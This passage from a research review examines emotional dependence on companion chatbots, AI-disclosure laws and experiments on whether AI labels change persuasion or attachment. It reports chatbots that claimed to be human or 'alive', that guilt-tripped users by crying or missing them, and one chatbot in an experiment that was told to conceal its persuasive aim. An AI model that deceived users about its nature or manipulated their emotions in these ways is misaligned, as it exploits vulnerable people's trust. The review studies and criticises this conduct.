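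The narrative synthesis cites research linking depressive symptoms with using chatbots for company, and other research linking low self-esteem, social anxiety and rumination with problematic use. As with loneliness, it is uncertain which causes which. Someone with depression may find a chatbot less tiring than a friend, and someone who stops seeing friends because they have a chatbot may become more depressed.

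In Suh and colleagues' follow-up, people who had reported a mental-health condition at the start did not have significantly more problematic use. This is only weak evidence that a condition doesn't raise the risk, because 74% of the people who dropped out had reported one, compared with 47% of those who stayed.

*Conversational AI and Personal Growth* reports that people with mild to moderate mental-health problems benefit most from conversational AI, and that people with severe problems may lack the motivation to use it productively. Who benefits is a separate question from who becomes dependent, since a severely depressed user might get little from a chatbot and still be unable to give it up.

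Results for depression don't necessarily apply to psychosis or autism. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion could harm a person with psychosis even if the person isn't fond of the chatbot. An autistic person might prefer a chatbot because it is patient or because typing is easier than talking, without necessarily depending on it. Researchers would need to study each condition separately and measure the harm relevant to it.

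### Most cases can come from the lower-risk group

Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are lonely and 800 are not. Suppose also that 15% of the lonely users become dependent, compared with 5% of the others. A lonely user is then three times as likely to become dependent, but the app has:

- 30 dependent users who are lonely (15% of 200)
- 40 dependent users who are not lonely (5% of 800)

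Lonely users are at higher risk, but they make up only 30 of the 70 cases, or 43%. Users who are not lonely outnumber them four to one, so lonely users would make up most of the cases only if their risk were more than four times as high. If the company offered help only to lonely users, it would miss 40 dependent people and reach 170 who were not dependent.

Liu and colleagues' survey gives a real example. If we count everyone in the two types with the highest problematic use as a case, there were 55 cases among the 158 people in the three lonely types (35%) and 74 among the 246 people in the other four (30%). Lonely users had a slightly higher rate, but 57% of the cases were not lonely. This estimate is crude because people of the same type differ in their level of problematic use.

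Helping the higher-risk group first can still make sense, since a counsellor who talks to 100 lonely users will find more dependent people than one who talks to 100 other users. But a safeguard that covers only that group could miss most of the people it is meant for.

### How strong is the evidence for each risk factor?

The table gives correlations where available. A "one-time survey" measured the risk factor and the outcome at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

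| Risk factor | Direction | Strength | Type of study | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait anthropomorphism | More connection after a conversation | Unclear | Correlational | Unclear |
| Seeing AI as humanlike or alive | More problematic use | Unclear | One-time surveys | Yes |
| Attachment anxiety | More problematic use, mixed results for intimacy | Strongest in people who humanise AI | One-time surveys | Partly |
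| Neuroticism | Stronger bonds or more intimacy | Unclear | Correlational | Yes, for bonds rather than harm |
| Loneliness | More problematic use | 0.29 at the same time, 0.03 over 14 months | One-time surveys and a follow-up | Only when measured at the same time |
| Depressive symptoms | More use for companionship | Unclear | One-time surveys | Unclear for dependence |
| Social or escape motives | More problematic use | 0.51 and 0.43 over a year | Follow-up of 114 people | Not yet |
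| Heavy voluntary use | More problematic use | 0.30 to 0.44 | One-time surveys and correlations within a trial | Yes |
| Trust in the chatbot | More dependence | Unclear | Correlations within a trial and other studies | Yes |
| Older age | More problematic use and intimacy | 0.31 for problematic use | Follow-up and a one-time survey | Conflicting evidence |

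## What must AI systems tell their users?

By late 2026, twelve US states, the European Union and China required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The rules differ on whom to tell and how often. New York requires companies to notify every user of an AI companion and repeat the notice every three hours. In California, companies must notify adults only if the chatbot would fool a reasonable person into thinking it was human, but people can also become attached to a chatbot they know is an AI.

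### The rules compared

| Rule | When it applies | What the notice must convey | How often | Users covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Any use of an AI companion | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | All | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 (general) | A reasonable person would think the chatbot human | It is artificially generated and not human | No interval | All | 1 January 2026 |
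| California, SB 243 (minors) | The company knows the user is a minor | It is AI and not human; take a break | Every three hours | Known minors | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Any use of a companion chatbot | It is artificially generated and not human | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | All | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (minors) | The user is a minor | The output is artificially generated; take a break | Every three hours | Minors | 1 January 2027 |
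| Eight other states | Varies | The user is dealing with an AI | At the start in some, repeated or constant in others | All, often with stricter rules for minors | Hawaii by September 2026, the rest in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Any AI that interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious | It is an AI; no fixed wording | By the first interaction; reminders likely for companions | All | 2 August 2026 |
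| China, Interim Measures | Services offering ongoing emotional interaction | It is an AI and not a real person | Every two hours, at least for dependent users | All, with extra duties for some | 15 July 2026 |

New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of the state's General Business Law, requires a clear notice that the user "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction and a reminder after three hours of continued use. The company need not show the opening notice more than once a day. If Ruth, the widowed bookkeeper, talks to her chatbot for an hour every evening, she will see one notice a day and never reach the three-hour reminder. The section does not specify how long a pause must be to restart the three hours.

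The law may not cover Ruth's chatbot. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Because the definition requires all three, it arguably leaves out a chatbot that never asks how Ruth feels unless she raises it. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could rely on that exclusion even if many customers use it for company.

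California defines companion chatbots more broadly but requires a weaker notice. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers chatbots that are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of the bill required reminders every three hours for all users, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Late amendments dropped the repeated reminders for adults and limited the general notice to chatbots that would mislead people. A later California Legislature analysis reports that the bill lost some of its support because of these and other changes.

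The Washington State Legislature started with a bill that had the same test as California's, but the enacted law requires notices for everyone, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that minors must get a reminder every hour. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks.

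The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* has a break-reminder provision for minors much like California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* gives the start dates of all three West Coast laws.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these four states' laws with those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. It reports that all twelve laws require companies to tell users they are communicating with an AI, although in California the duty to tell adults is conditional. In Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, the laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July, probably because it included laws on other kinds of chatbot, such as those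 offering therapy.

The EU rule applies whether or not a chatbot offers companionship. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed some duties to mark AI-generated content, but not the duty to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) rule out notices such as a line in the terms and conditions or a vague label like "assistant".

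The Commission says one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. But it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier situations, including those involving AI companions, children or users in distress. It sets no interval for these reminders and warns that people may stop noticing banners they see too often.

In China, companies must tell users of emotional-interaction services that they are dealing with an AI and not a real person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must also show a pop-up reminder, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm lists a reminder after every two hours of continuous use alongside this duty, but the two-hour reminder may apply to all users. To comply, companies must look for signs of dependence, which the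 notice rules in New York and California do not require.

### When it is already obvious that the chatbot is an AI

California's test and the EU's exception are both based on the idea that people don't need to be told what they already know. That is sensible for a customer-service bot, which might pass for an employee. But people often choose a companion app because it offers an AI. Someone who downloads an "AI girlfriend", picks her hair colour and writes her backstory knows that she is software. California doesn't require a notice for adults if no reasonable person would mistake the AI for a human. A company that openly advertises its product as AI is therefore less likely to have to say so during the conversation.

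Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, warned that such exceptions could remove the notice where emotional risks are greatest, such as on ChatGPT or with characters that users create for themselves on Character.ai. An exempt company may still choose to show a notice. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that California does not explain how to apply its test, and suggests that companies disclose in case users sue.

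The Commission has since interpreted the EU exception narrowly. It applies only when there is almost no doubt that the system is an AI, and people's general knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough. Companies can't rely on it for a system open to the public if that public includes vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that the system is an AI. The Commission's examples of obvious cases include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in some single-player games.

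On this reading, few companion apps would be exempt from the EU rule. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rule authoritatively. The exception refers to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", and a company could argue that such a person knows what an AI companion is. New York and Washington require the notice whether or not users already know this.

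### Deception, informed choice, long sessions and dependence

A notice might prevent deception, help people make informed choices, interrupt long sessions or reduce dependence. These aims require different notices. A sentence at the start of a conversation may be enough to prevent deception, but it won't interrupt a session that has gone on for hours.

The EU's main aims are to prevent deception and help people make informed choices. The Commission says that telling people they are talking to an AI should also help them avoid relying on it too much and judge how far to trust it. It mentions emotional attachment and dependence when listing situations in which a single notice may not be enough.

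Officials have described a purpose for New York's notices, though the notice section itself does not give one. The governor's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use". In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assemblymember Alex Bores accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but said they start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached.

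California's record is less consistent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 243 as an attempt to address "emotional manipulation risks", particularly those involving suicide and self-harm. At that stage, the bill would have required a reminder to every user every three hours. The final version requires one for adults only when they might mistake the chatbot for a human, so for them the notice mainly prevents deception. The reminder for minors to take a break is more clearly meant to interrupt long sessions.

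The other state laws also combine several aims. Oregon's break reminder is meant to interrupt long sessions. Washington has separate rules to address deception, by barring claims to be human, and emotional attachment, by barring the manipulation of minors. JCOTS found that recent chatbot laws overwhelmingly focused on emotional and relational risks, including dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking.

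The Chinese rules link reminders to dependence most directly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. Article 1 of the final measures, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, gives broader aims, including national security, the public interest and the healthy development of these services. But the article on reminders mentions users who show signs of excessive dependence.

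A disclosure notice prevents deception if people who see it understand that they are talking to an AI. To show that it also reduces dependence, researchers would need to find that people become less dependent, including those who already knew they were talking to an AI. The interval between reminders needs evidence too. The texts of the New York and California laws contain no reason for their three-hour interval, and China chose two hours.

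### New York's limits on simulated emotion for minors

New York has also begun to regulate how chatbots behave with children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports. From 1 January 2027, it will prohibit twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets them out. Several are forms of relationship-seeking behaviour:

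- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or experiences human emotions
- implying that it has a personal relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal information from a previous session or from more than twelve hours earlier

Other prohibited features include encouraging self-harm, secrecy or isolation. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that they feel guilty and stay.

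The new law adds to Article 47 and covers far more chatbots. It applies to generative AI that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it can cover general assistants. A research or customer-service tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects.

The law will also affect adults. Before offering any of the features prohibited for minors, a company must use an approved or reasonable method to establish that the user is not a minor, and the user's own statement is not enough. Ruth may therefore have to prove her age before her chatbot can tell her that it missed her. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

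S9051B also goes beyond identity disclosure by prohibiting features that deceive minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". A chatbot could correctly tell a child that it is an AI and still break the law by adding that it feels lonely. Like some other official documents, the provision treats the absence of sentience as settled.

Critics say the law is too broad. Brinsa describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet containing peanuts. The limit on using personal information shared earlier might prevent the chatbot from warning the child. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law could restrict tutoring and homework tools and that its vagueness raises free-speech concerns. Read literally, the ban on suggesting that the chatbot is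 a human character could stop a history tutor from playing Julius Caesar.

California has taken a different approach in SB 1119, which its governor signed in September. Levy reports that it requires companies to assess and reduce risks to children and undergo independent audits. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the July version of the bill, which would have limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. If those limits remain in the final law, a child will never reach the three-hour reminder in SB 243 unless a parent changes the settings.

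### How companies show the notices

Companies have considerable freedom in how they comply. The Commission's examples of suitable notices include an opening message, a permanent label and a spoken statement. A chatbot could therefore keep an "AI" label beside the text box throughout, or show only an opening line that soon scrolls out of view.

Public reports may reveal little about which methods companies choose. From July 2027, California will require companies to report annually the number of referrals to crisis services, but not the number of AI notices. The July version of SB 1119 would have kept audit reports confidential, apart from limited sharing with researchers and government agencies. JCOTS notes a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots. A researcher could check the reminders directly by using each product for more than three hours and recording when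 a notice appears, its wording and whether it interrupts the conversation.

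## Does knowing it is an AI stop people becoming attached?

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI does not reliably prevent attachment. Many attached users know exactly what they are talking to, and some still feel guilty about neglecting it. A reminder can correct users who are mistaken about what the system is, but these users are not. It is less clear whether knowing makes attachment weaker or less common, because most of the evidence comes from people who are already attached.

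### ELIZA's users

The best-known example comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. He recalled in 1967 that his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time before she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched the archives for the secretary's name, are confident that she used ELIZA. Later writers have often confused her with the "young lady" in the program's most famous published conversation, who may be a composite of several users.

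The story is weaker evidence of attachment than its fame suggests. The secretary may have wanted privacy just because she was typing about her personal life and her boss was watching. Weizenbaum drew a much stronger conclusion, writing in 1976 that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Unlike the secretary, some other users did not know that ELIZA was a program. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. A notice saying so might have helped them.

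### Replika users who felt needed

For *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues searched Reddit's Replika forum for posts containing words related to mental health, such as "lonely" and "therapist". Removing duplicates and irrelevant posts left 582 posts by 500 users, written between June 2017 and April 2021. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material. Two of them labelled what was happening in 90 posts and grouped the labels into broader codes. One then applied the codes to every post and met two colleagues each week to discuss them.

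Their central category was emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that users wanted to continue even when it distressed them. It differed from dependence on social media, for example, because users thought about what the chatbot needed from them. One felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika by being negative around it. A third said Replika "began to cry" when told it would be deleted. The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

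Users generally recognised that Replika was not human. One user wrote that "she's not real" but also that the two of them "really" loved each other. But Replika described itself as "real" and "alive", and when users asked whether it was sentient, it gave answers such as "I might be". A user could therefore know that Replika was software and still believe that it suffered when ignored.

Users described harmful experiences in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. Since the researchers searched for words such as "suicidal" and "panic attack", these numbers don't show that Replika harms more people than it helps.

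### Teenagers' posts about companion chatbots

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. The researchers narrowed these down by keyword, then used a language model to judge whether each poster was probably aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled teenage counted as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Nobody checked the posters' real ages. The final collection contained 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts, which the researchers sorted into 53 topics.

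They concluded that awareness that the AI was artificial "did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief, or distress". One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. Another felt that a character had died when an update changed its personality. A third had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. (The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect their authors.)

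Guilt is the most surprising of these reactions in someone who knows what a chatbot is, because it makes little sense unless the chatbot can be hurt. Grief doesn't depend on that belief, since people can grieve for anything they valued and lost, including something they made. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes Mike, who had created a chatbot named Anne on an app called Soulmate. When the app closed in 2023, he felt he was "losing the love of my life". Reminding him that Anne was an AI would not have given him a reason to miss her less.

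### What forum posts can't show

These posts show that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is an AI, but not how often this happens. Suppose that knowing keeps 90 out of every 100 users from becoming attached. The other ten might still write on a forum about loving something they know is artificial, while the 90 would have no reason to post. A researcher reading the forum would see much the same posts if knowing had no effect.

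The methods also favoured bad experiences. Namvarpour and colleagues' keyword search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and their instructions for choosing passages prioritised dependence and difficulty stopping. That was reasonable for a study of overreliance, but it makes the number of posts on each topic weak evidence about teenagers in general. Smith, Bradbury and Karney, psychologists who study close relationships, warn in their 2025 review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that forum research probably oversamples the most shocking conversations.

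One survey suggests that people can become attached to a chatbot without believing that AI is sentient. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users who had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month. On a scale from 0 to 10, Replika users rated their love for their chatbot at 6.62 on average, though only 27% of them thought any AI was already sentient. ChatGPT users gave an average rating of 2.44, and 9% of them thought any AI was sentient.

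Users who believe AI is sentient don't account for all of that love. Even if they had all given the maximum score of 10, the other Replika users would have averaged about 5.4, more than twice the ChatGPT figure. These were heavy users, recruited partly through fan communities, so the numbers don't describe everyone who tries Replika. But among committed users, strong affection is common even without a belief that AI is sentient.

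### Knowing and feeling at the same time

Smith and colleagues borrow the term "dual consciousness" from earlier work to describe feeling connected to a chatbot while knowing that it can't truly care about you. They quote a Replika user who was genuinely happy with the chatbot despite knowing "in the back of my head" that she was an AI.

Manoli and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 30 of their participants. One man called himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but he distinguished this "make-believe" world from real life. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive, yet would have hesitated to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it". About half of the Replika users, however, attributed genuine humanlike qualities to their chatbots.

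There are at least three explanations of how people can know and feel such different things, and they make different predictions about reminders.

Smith and colleagues describe a model in which people process a chatbot conversation in two stages. People first respond automatically and socially, and the chatbot feels quite human. They then reflect that it is a machine, which can weaken the feeling of connection. Some users, especially lonely ones, skip the second stage. Manoli and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that conversations felt real at the time but seemed impossible to take as real on reflection.

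On this view, a reminder should weaken the connection by making people reflect on what the chatbot is. It should mainly affect users who had stopped thinking about this, and the effect should fade as the conversation resumes. This is the best argument for repeating the notice, and it is close to Assemblymember Alex Bores' argument for New York's law. But the view doesn't easily explain the teenager who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because that user had already reflected that the chatbot wasn't real and still felt guilty.

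Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) argue in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* that users can know a chatbot is engineered and still engage with it as a humanlike companion. Similarly, people cry at films without believing that the actors have died. If they are right, reminding users that a chatbot is not a person would break their absorption and probably annoy them, but it would not teach them anything, and they could soon become absorbed again.

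Learning how the illusion works might be more disruptive. Yun and colleagues had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a chatbot that pursued conversational goals they didn't know about. The researchers then revealed those goals and the strategies behind them. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. This was closer to disclosing Day's intent than to telling participants it was an AI. It suggests that people who know what a chatbot is can still learn something that changes how they feel about it, though 22 people are too few to show how common each reaction is.

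The comparison with fiction is also limited because Replika often told users that it had missed them. Characters in a novel don't react to a reader's absence, so readers can put down the book without feeling that they have abandoned anyone.

Some users have thought about what a chatbot is and decided that a relationship with one is worth having. For *Before and After Lockdown* (2023), Lopez Torres interviewed 20 Replika users twice over about a year. More than half liked technology and had a general idea of how AI works. Some trusted their chatbot more because it was not human, and one complained that other people were "not genuine enough". The Debrief reports a study of Replika romances in which many participants preferred talking to the chatbot to talking to people. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a woman whose disability makes it hard to leave home. She valued her Replika because it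 probably wouldn't reject her.

Reminding these users that the chatbot is an AI repeats something they already like about it. The reminder should have no effect on their attachment, and might even reassure them. It might also encourage them to confide more, which is a separate worry. A sceptic could reply that people often become attached first and find reasons later, and that interviews invite them to do so. But the users in Lopez Torres' study who gave up Replika mainly blamed technical limitations and changes to the app. They had known from the start that it was an AI, so discovering this was not among their main reasons.

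More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Ruth, the widowed bookkeeper, might have decided that an evening chat does her good, become absorbed in it as she would in a novel, and still feel an automatic pang when she closes the window. Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring her sense of connection just before a reminder that she is talking to an AI, just after it and again the next day. A brief dip would fit an automatic response or an interruption to her absorption, while no change would fit a considered decision that the chats do her good. None of the three explanations predicts that reminders will lastingly reduce attachment among people who already know they are talking to an AI, unless frequent reminders teach them to reflect without being prompted.

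### Chatbots that claim to be human

A reminder has more to offer when the chatbot itself misleads people. In November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on several companion services whether they were human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, reproduces the answers:

- On Character.AI, an Oscar Wilde chatbot replied that it was "quite human, I assure you". Another character also claimed to be human and mentioned travelling through time.
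- On Nastia, one chatbot claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Another admitted that it was "not quite human" but felt "very much alive".
- On Nomi, a chatbot answered that it was definitely human. When Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it replied that it couldn't say whether it was one.
- On Kindroid, a chatbot claimed to be mostly human and, again, a time traveller.
- Pi answered that it was an AI.

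Some of these answers are probably harmless to adults. Anyone who starts a conversation with Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, should understand that the reply is fiction. The "flesh and blood" answer is more worrying because it came with no obvious sign of fiction, and the chatbot then asked why Phillips had wondered. A clear notice would give a confused user true information, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe a line of standard text or the friendly reply that contradicts it. That is a good reason for rules like Washington's against chatbots claiming to be human.

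Phillips' examples show that chatbots still make such claims, but a handful of conversations can't show how often they do or how many users believe them.

### Users who lose track of what is real

Several users in Laestadius and colleagues' study mentioned forgetting that Replika was not human. A periodic reminder suits these users best, since they already know it isn't human and only need to recall it. A reminder might do less for a user in the teenagers' study who sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or in ordinary life. That confusion arose later, when no notice was on the screen.

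Delusions are harder to address because people hold them firmly despite strong evidence against them, so the notice is unlikely to change their minds. Someone convinced that a real woman is trapped inside the app could take the notice as proof that the company is hiding her. Someone who believes that the AI has awakened, or that a god speaks through it, could accept the notice and keep the belief, because neither belief requires the chatbot to be human. These are predictions based on the definition of a delusion, not experimental findings. The forum studies did not diagnose anyone, so they can't show how many users have such beliefs or how those users respond to a reminder.

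## What have experiments on disclosure found?

In the best experiment on disclosure so far, telling people they were talking to an AI did not make the chatbot less persuasive, but almost all of them already knew. Telling them the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Other experiments show that people find a kind message less caring when they think an AI wrote it, but the comparison is with people who think a human wrote the same message. There seems to be no trial of whether periodic reminders reduce attachment or dependence over several weeks.

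### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. The chatbot was told to use facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

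The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- **No notice.** These 509 people saw a plain chat window.
- **AI label.** These 494 people first saw a card, for at least ten seconds, stating that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner with the same message stayed on screen during the chat.
- **AI label and intent.** These 497 people saw the same card with a warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The card named the policy the chatbot would promote and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its aim.

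All three groups used the same chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the statement of intent. The table shows the differences between groups after adjusting for participants' initial views.

| Outcome (scale) | AI label compared with no notice | Intent disclosure compared with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for the policy (0–100) | +0.06 | −6.83 |
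| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Feeling that it tried to manipulate them (1–7) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Arguing against it in their heads (1–7) | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger (1–7) | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Support for penalising the campaign behind it (1–7) | −0.04 | +0.35 |

None of the AI label's effects was statistically significant. All the effects of the intent disclosure were, except the one on anger.

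People who read the chatbot's instructions stayed engaged, sending slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Of those who read the instructions, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label. Only 79% correctly recalled the warning afterwards, so some had not taken it in. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the warning reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who had.

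### How to show that a label does almost nothing

An ordinary significance test can't show that a label has no effect, because a study that is too small can miss a real one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction (about 0.15 standard deviations) as practically zero.

They then ran two tests. One asked whether the data ruled out a reduction of 3.7 points or more, and the other whether the data ruled out an increase of that size. The data ruled out both. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the range, and it ran from −1.97 to 2.08. (The interval is 90% and not the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.)

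With 150 participants instead of 1,500, the interval would have run from about −6 to 6, so the researchers could not have ruled out either a useful or a harmful effect.

The choice of 3.7 points is a matter of judgement. A regulator might well care about a reduction of that size, which is more than a quarter of the chatbot's total effect. But the interval also makes a reduction of more than about two points unlikely, so the label probably removed less than a sixth of the effect.

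The same method ruled out a difference of 5.2 points or more in warmth towards the chatbot. Warmth is the outcome closest to attachment, but these people had spent a few minutes with a political campaign chatbot, so their feelings are poor evidence about someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year.

### Almost everyone already knew

When the researchers asked participants afterwards whom they had been talking to, 98% of those who had seen no AI label said it was an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label. Of the participants who had seen one, 98% recalled it correctly.

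Because the question came after the chat, some participants may have worked out the answer from the chatbot's polished, fact-filled replies. Only about ten people in the no-notice group gave a different answer, which is far too few to show how a label affects someone who is mistaken.

A natural explanation is that disclosure matters when it corrects a false belief and does little when people already know the fact. The intent disclosure fits this explanation, because participants could not read the chatbot's instructions themselves. To test it, we need studies in which the AI label told people something new.

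### When an AI label is news but makes no difference

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, whereas only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI was the author.

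The arguments moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label still made no detectable difference to that (a change of 0.1 points compared with no label, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Correcting a false belief is therefore not enough to change how people respond. Readers seem to have judged the arguments, such as one for paying athletes, on their quality, which doesn't depend on who wrote them.

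Experiments with live debates about false beliefs have given conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory or other dubious belief they held. The researchers described the chatbot as either an AI or an "expert". The description made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. But only 45% of the "expert" group clearly took the chatbot for a human, and 21% suspected it was an AI.

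By contrast, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that debating COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot reduced people's belief much less when they knew it was an AI. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points, compared with about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

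That comparison left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Trusting people may be easier to persuade, so removing the doubters from only one group could have exaggerated the difference. But the 87 were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, and the effect remained after adjusting for a difference in gender.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health. Their participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically explained much of the gap in persuasion.

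Doubts about neutrality also reduced persuasion in a US experiment with 2,144 people who held a misconception about economics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some of them that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning made the chatbot 28% less successful at correcting the misconception, and people argued with the chatbot more. A general statement that AI models have biases and that companies try to correct them had less effect.

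These results suggest a narrower rule, that a disclosure changes people's response when it tells them something new and relevant to why they were responding as they did. When people respond to an argument about policy, the arguer's motives are often relevant, but the fact that it is a machine may not be.

### The same sympathy from a human or an AI

An AI label weakens a comforting message more than it weakens an argument, such as a case for paying athletes. This is to be expected, because much of the value of sympathy lies in somebody caring.

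*AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, tested the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who recipients thought had written it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

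Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed each one to either a human or an AI. People rated the replies attributed to a human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People also found a reply less empathic if they suspected that a human had used AI to write it.

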